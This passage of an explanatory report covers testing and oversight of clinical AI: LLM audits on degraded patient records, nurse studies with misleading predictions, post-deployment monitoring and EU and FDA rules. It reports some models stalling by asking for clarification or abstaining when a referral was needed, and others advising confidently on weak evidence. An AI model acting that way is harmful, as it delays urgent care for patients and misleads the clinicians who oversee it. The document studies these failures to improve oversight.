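Some models identified the danger but chose the wrong cautious action. In one scenario, a request to give a patient potassium was based on a low morning result, but a newer result was high and had a note that the sample might be damaged. Gemma described the danger and then abstained, with 95% confidence, when it should have referred the case. In the thyroid scenario, it listed the symptoms of an overdose and asked for clarification. Llama asked for clarification in 70% of the cases that required a referral and referred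 only 10%.

A benchmark that counts any abstention or question as a success would give these responses full marks, even though a question may only delay care for a patient who needs it urgently.

The safety instructions included a checklist of problems to look for and a statement that missing a necessary referral was worse than making an unnecessary one. Of the 100 test cases that required a referral, Qwen3-4B referred 54, up from 46 without the instructions, and Qwen3.5-9B referred 68, up from 52. But Gemma referred only 52, down from 64, because it asked for clarification more often. The other two models hardly changed.

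Gemma's expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.165 to 0.161, so a developer who checked only average calibration would have missed the harm. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the 320 test cases came from only 32 scenarios.

#### A fix that depended on wording

Zheng and colleagues also tried overriding the models' choices. A rule based only on stated confidence changed none of them. Adding a search for phrases that suggest danger, conflict or missing information reduced the rate of missed referrals from 32–97% to 12–24%, but 7–17% of the cases that needed no referral now got one.

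The search also failed when the wording changed. It found all 30 phrases it was designed to find and none of 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". Testers should therefore vary the wording as well as the evidence.

The audit does not show an inversion, because it compares confidence between right and wrong decisions rather than between complete and degraded records, and because asking for clarification is weaker advice than answering. It shows more clearly that some models kept answering when the evidence no longer supported an answer. The error rates depend on one researcher's judgment of which actions were right, which no clinicians reviewed. They also may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, since all five models tested were small.

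### Testing the person and the system together

None of these tests included a user. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing to measure how people perform when a system's output is good, mediocre or poor. In a study they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases.

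Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). There were four conditions:

- no AI help
- an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

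Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other patients. If their average concern without AI were 7 for emergencies and 4 for others, a 100% decline would reduce the three-point gap to zero, and a 120% decline would mean they worried slightly more about the patients who were not emergencies.

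Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This suggests that when a display puts a prominent risk figure beside the evidence, people may look only at the figure.

Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that were difficult for the algorithm, but they got those cases wrong when the screen showed a misleading prediction. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately might therefore have led a designer to expect, wrongly, that nurses would catch the algorithm's mistakes. Simulations of abstention can fail for the same reason.

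An average can also hide this damage. If predictions were as good as possible for 90% of patients and as misleading as possible for the other 10%, with gains and losses in the middle of the reported ranges, participants would still do about 43% better on average. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails.

This kind of testing is slow and expensive. Most of the participants were undergraduates looking at past cases, so experienced nurses on a ward might respond differently. The study also varied how accurate the predictions were, but not how strongly the system presented them. To test for an inversion, researchers could give one group of doctors the degraded records with the program's actual advice and another group the same records without it. If the first group did worse than the second as more evidence went missing,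 the advice would be doing harm in the cases where the program had the least information.

### Monitoring in use

No test covers every situation, so a hospital also has to monitor the program once doctors are using it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for such monitoring.

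The easiest check is to measure how often and how firmly the program advises treatment for patients with no missing inputs, one missing input and so on. This doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. If either measure rises with the number of missing inputs, the hospital would know where to repeat the removal test. The rise alone would not prove a defect, because patients with incomplete records may be sicker.

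#### Overrides

An override is a decision to reject the system's advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams regularly review clusters of overrides, along with alert rates, near misses and other signals. Many overrides for one kind of patient may mean that the system's advice for those patients is poor.

A low overall override rate may mean that the advice is good or that doctors no longer check it. Suppose 8% of recommendations are wrong for patients with complete records, and 40% are wrong for patients with several missing results. If doctors override 10% of recommendations in both groups, that would suggest they do not adjust to the weaker advice.

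#### Outcomes after an abstention

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) recommends continuing to monitor errors in the cases a system handles itself, and recalibrating the system or returning to full human review if problems appear. Hospitals should also follow the patients on whom the system abstained. In the respiratory study by Jabbour and colleagues, doctors missed more treatments after an abstention, which monitoring only the answered cases would not reveal.

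These misses are hard to count because an infection that nobody tests for may never enter the record. The hospital could review a random sample of patients for whom the program abstained, including those doctors did not treat, and compare their miss rate with the rate for similar patients before the hospital adopted the program.

#### Drift in confidence

The link between confidence and error can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose that in January the program is right for 95% of 800 high-confidence patients and 60% of 200 low-confidence ones. By June it is right for 88% of both groups. Overall accuracy is 88% in both months, but in June the doctor can no longer use the program's confidence to judge which recommendations are more likely to be right.

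*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes two ways to detect such changes. One updates the calibration curve as confirmed diagnoses arrive and raises a warning when the error passes a limit. The other estimates calibration from patterns in new patients' data, which is faster because it doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. But it would probably miss a new strain that changed who was infected without changing the measurements. Either method should check calibration separately for unusual patients.

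### What the rules require

#### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output correctly and detect unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and to "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

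They are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

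Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a system to weaken its advice or abstain when it is uncertain. It also does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch bad advice, though other parts of the Act cover accuracy and monitoring after sale. Making overseers aware of automation bias seems a weak safeguard, because people may not notice when an AI has misled them, as in the knee-scan study. A system could include a warning about automation bias and an override button and still give its strongest recommendations when it is most uncertain.

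#### The FDA's guidance

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains which programs for health professionals count as medical devices under US law. A program must meet four criteria to fall outside the device rules. One is that professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and do not rely primarily on them.

On this criterion, the guidance nearly addresses inversion by recommending that the program show what is unknown about the patient, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". An infection program that silently filled in a missing blood marker would not follow this advice. The guidance also warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and that it increases when decisions are urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the criterion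 and remains under the device rules.

Another passage links the strength of advice to certainty. Its examples of software that would not be a focus of FDA oversight include a program that suggests several diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This is sensible, but a program that is wrongly 97% confident in a diagnosis for an unusual patient would meet that condition by its own estimates.

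In its guidance, the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to show that professionals can review the basis for the advice. It does not ask developers to show that advice weakens as evidence disappears, or to follow patients after the system abstains. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer whose program warns doctors about infections therefore cannot be sure whether the device rules would apply to a warning that gives the doctor a few hours to respond.
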